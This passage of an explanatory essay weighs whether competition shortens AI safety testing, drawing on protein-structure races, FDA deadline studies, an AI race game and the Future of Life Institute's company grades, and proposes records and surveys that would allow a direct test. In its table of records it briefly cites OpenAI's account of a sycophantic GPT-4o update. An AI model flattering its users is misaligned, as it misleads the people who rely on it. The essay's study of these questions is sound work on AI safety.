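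When Hill and Stein directly compared protein structures from actual races with the rest, the racing teams had worked about five months less, but the quality was almost the same. They think this measure is too noisy because quality depends on the competition a team fears, not the competition that actually appears. When they used human proteins as a proxy for competition, because these attract more medical interest, they again found lower quality. That result holds only if human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason. Similarly, a study of AI that counted only launches close to a rival's could miss a real effect.

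Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a competing team either almost certainly existed or almost certainly did not. Scientists who expected a competitor said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but they scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a wider survey with 8,237 responses, expected competition shortened projects in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all.

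The scientists therefore expected to lose a third of their time but very few of their checks, though they may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip some. If the answers are honest, people in a hurry mostly squeeze the same tasks into fewer days, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did with GPT-4o when some worked 20-hour days. Developers would then drop fewer tests than the number of lost days implies. That number would be a weaker guide to how well staff did the remaining tests, and data from the protein archive suggest that rushed work is worse.

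### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the effect of deadlines, not competition. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the agency fees, and it must review most applications within a set time or risk losing that money. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals bunched before these limits. For priority drugs under the new law, the approval rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the law.

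Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, a severe safety warning on the label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suspect that the last stage of review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks, suffers most.

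*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed this finding, reporting that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had also disputed an earlier study that Carpenter published in 2008.

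Carpenter had to correct that earlier study as well. He accepted that the FDA had found mistakes but said that the FDA's records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

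There is much better evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved than that they made drugs less safe. Regulators can also rush without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes worldwide surges in approvals at the ends of months and years that no specific policy caused. It suggests that regulators give some drugs from these busy periods a second review before final clearance. Calendar dates alone seem to make people hurry, so a rushed AI launch is not in itself evidence of competition.

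### What carries over to AI developers

Both kinds of study make it more plausible that competition could shorten testing at an AI company. Hill and Stein expect the effect where coming second does serious harm and extra time steadily improves the work. Extra time improves elicitation up to a point, but adds little to an automated test that finishes overnight. Coming second is probably less harmful for an AI developer, which can try again with another launch two months later, than for a biologist, who can't be the first to publish a protein structure once someone else has.

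The drug studies more closely match what happens inside a company once managers have fixed a release date. Testers at OpenAI in May 2024 faced a date they couldn't move, much like an FDA reviewer in the sixth month of a review. But Congress set the reviewers' deadline, and the reviewers were judging somebody else's product. A developer chooses its own date, can change it, and loses sales while it waits.

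AI also lacks a good comparison group. Structural genomics groups have less reason to race than other laboratories doing the same work, but every developer of frontier models competes for customers or investors. Safety tests have no agreed quality score comparable to the protein archive's resolution figures.

There are also too few releases to reliably tell an effect of competition from luck. Suppose a researcher had 12 models, six of them released close to a rival's launch, and two of the 12 had serious faults. Luck alone would put both faulty models among those six almost one time in four. If four models were faulty, luck would put all four there only 3% of the time. But a difference that large would be surprising, since even the disputed drug studies found that most rushed drugs had no severe problem.

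### Games about racing

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, because the researcher decides who competes with whom. In a laboratory experiment published by Leo Tiokhin and Maxime Derex in 2019, players gathered information before guessing the answer to a question. Those who competed gathered less information and guessed less accurately. Hill and Stein cite the experiment as a test of an idea similar to theirs.

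*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more recent game, this one about AI, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

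The paper concludes that unsafe choices arose from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. Its mathematical model includes one type of player who always develops safely, one who never does, and two who adapt their choices. The model reproduced the effect of changing the maximum risk and showed how competition can favour players who turn to unsafe development under certain conditions.

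The experiment varied only the maximum risk, and every pair faced the same kind of race, so it cannot show how participants would have behaved without a rival. It also did not assign players to be ahead or behind. A player could end up behind by choosing safe development earlier, so players who were behind may have differed from those in front in other ways. Falling behind plausibly affected players' choices, but the experiment tested this less directly than it tested the level of risk.

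The game probably understates the danger in one way, because the players bore the risk themselves. A developer that releases a misaligned model passes much of the risk to its users and the public, so it has less reason to be careful. The game probably overstates the danger in another way, because the players could only pick one of two options, each with known consequences. A company's managers can hire more testers, restrict access to a model or release it with some features switched off, and they also have regulators, courts and their own staff to worry about.

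The idea that companies hurry most when they are behind fits some of the record. xAI was catching up when it released Grok 4 with few apparent safeguards, and Altman declared a code red after Google had overtaken OpenAI. The idea fits GPT-4o less well, since OpenAI was a leader in May 2024 and reportedly still hurried to get ahead of Google.

### Different grades, same rivals

If rivalry alone decided how carefully companies test, companies with the same rivals should look much alike. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough check. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the edition of July 2025, the month in which xAI released Grok 4, the overall grades were:

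| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |
| Zhipu | F |
| DeepSeek | F |

These companies were competing for many of the same users, but the gap between the top and the bottom is wide. Only the three highest-ranked companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Much of the gap must come from something other than the presence of rivals, such as the founders' beliefs, the number of safety staff, or their country's laws and customs. OpenAI still had strong external testing in the institute's summer 2026 edition, after a year of harder competition.

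Competitive pressure varied between the companies. A company that sells mainly to large businesses may gain customers by looking careful, while one that is far behind may have more to gain from speed. If so, competition would explain some of the differences between the grades. But xAI and DeepSeek also started later than the three leading companies, and a late start could lead to poor safety work even without competition.

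The grades also mostly reflect companies' policies and disclosures rather than their testing, so a secretive company that tests well would get a low mark. The panel's judgement is partly subjective, and the institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

The comparison also cannot reveal an effect that is the same for every company. If competition took two weeks off everyone's testing, a developer that would have tested for eight weeks would test for six, and one that would have tested for three would test for one. The gap between them would be five weeks either way, so it would not show the time both had lost. In July 2025 no company scored above D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. Competition could have weakened all of their plans, or the low scores could simply reflect how hard the problem is.

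### Records that would allow a direct test

Carpenter's critics could dispute his findings because applications, approvals and later warnings leave dated records. AI developers have published only fragments of the equivalent.

| Record | What it would help to establish | Nearest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing plan written before a rival's announcement | How much testing the company intended | No full plan for any major launch |
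| Dated log of testers' access to each checkpoint | How long testers had the version that users received | METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Staff hours for each kind of test | Whether longer days or more people made up for lost time | 3,526 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5.3-Codex's filter |
| Launch dates considered, moved and refused | Whether a rival changed the date | Altman's July 2025 post delaying the open-weight model |
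| Faults found after release | Whether more testing would have caught them | OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update |

The list of faults could mislead, because popular models have more users to find problems, and a company that monitors its models poorly will report fewer problems. Researchers would have to adjust the number of faults for usage, and ask people who do not know the launch history to judge which faults an ordinary test should have caught.

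With such records, researchers could run a useful test on even one developer. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors in late January 2025, when OpenAI and its competitors already had models in testing. A researcher could compare the hours that staff spent testing models close to launch in the weeks before and after the alarm, using models months from launch to account for other changes at the company. If testing fell sharply only for the models close to launch, and staff cut alignment evaluations as part of that drop, R1 would be the most likely cause. Repeating the comparison for several surprise launches would help rule out coincidence.

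An easier approach would be to copy the biologists' survey. Researchers could give testers at several companies the same imaginary model and test results, tell a random half that a competitor was about to launch, and ask everyone which tests they would still run. Anonymous answers would protect staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. The survey would provide weaker evidence than logs of real launches, but companies would not need to share their records.
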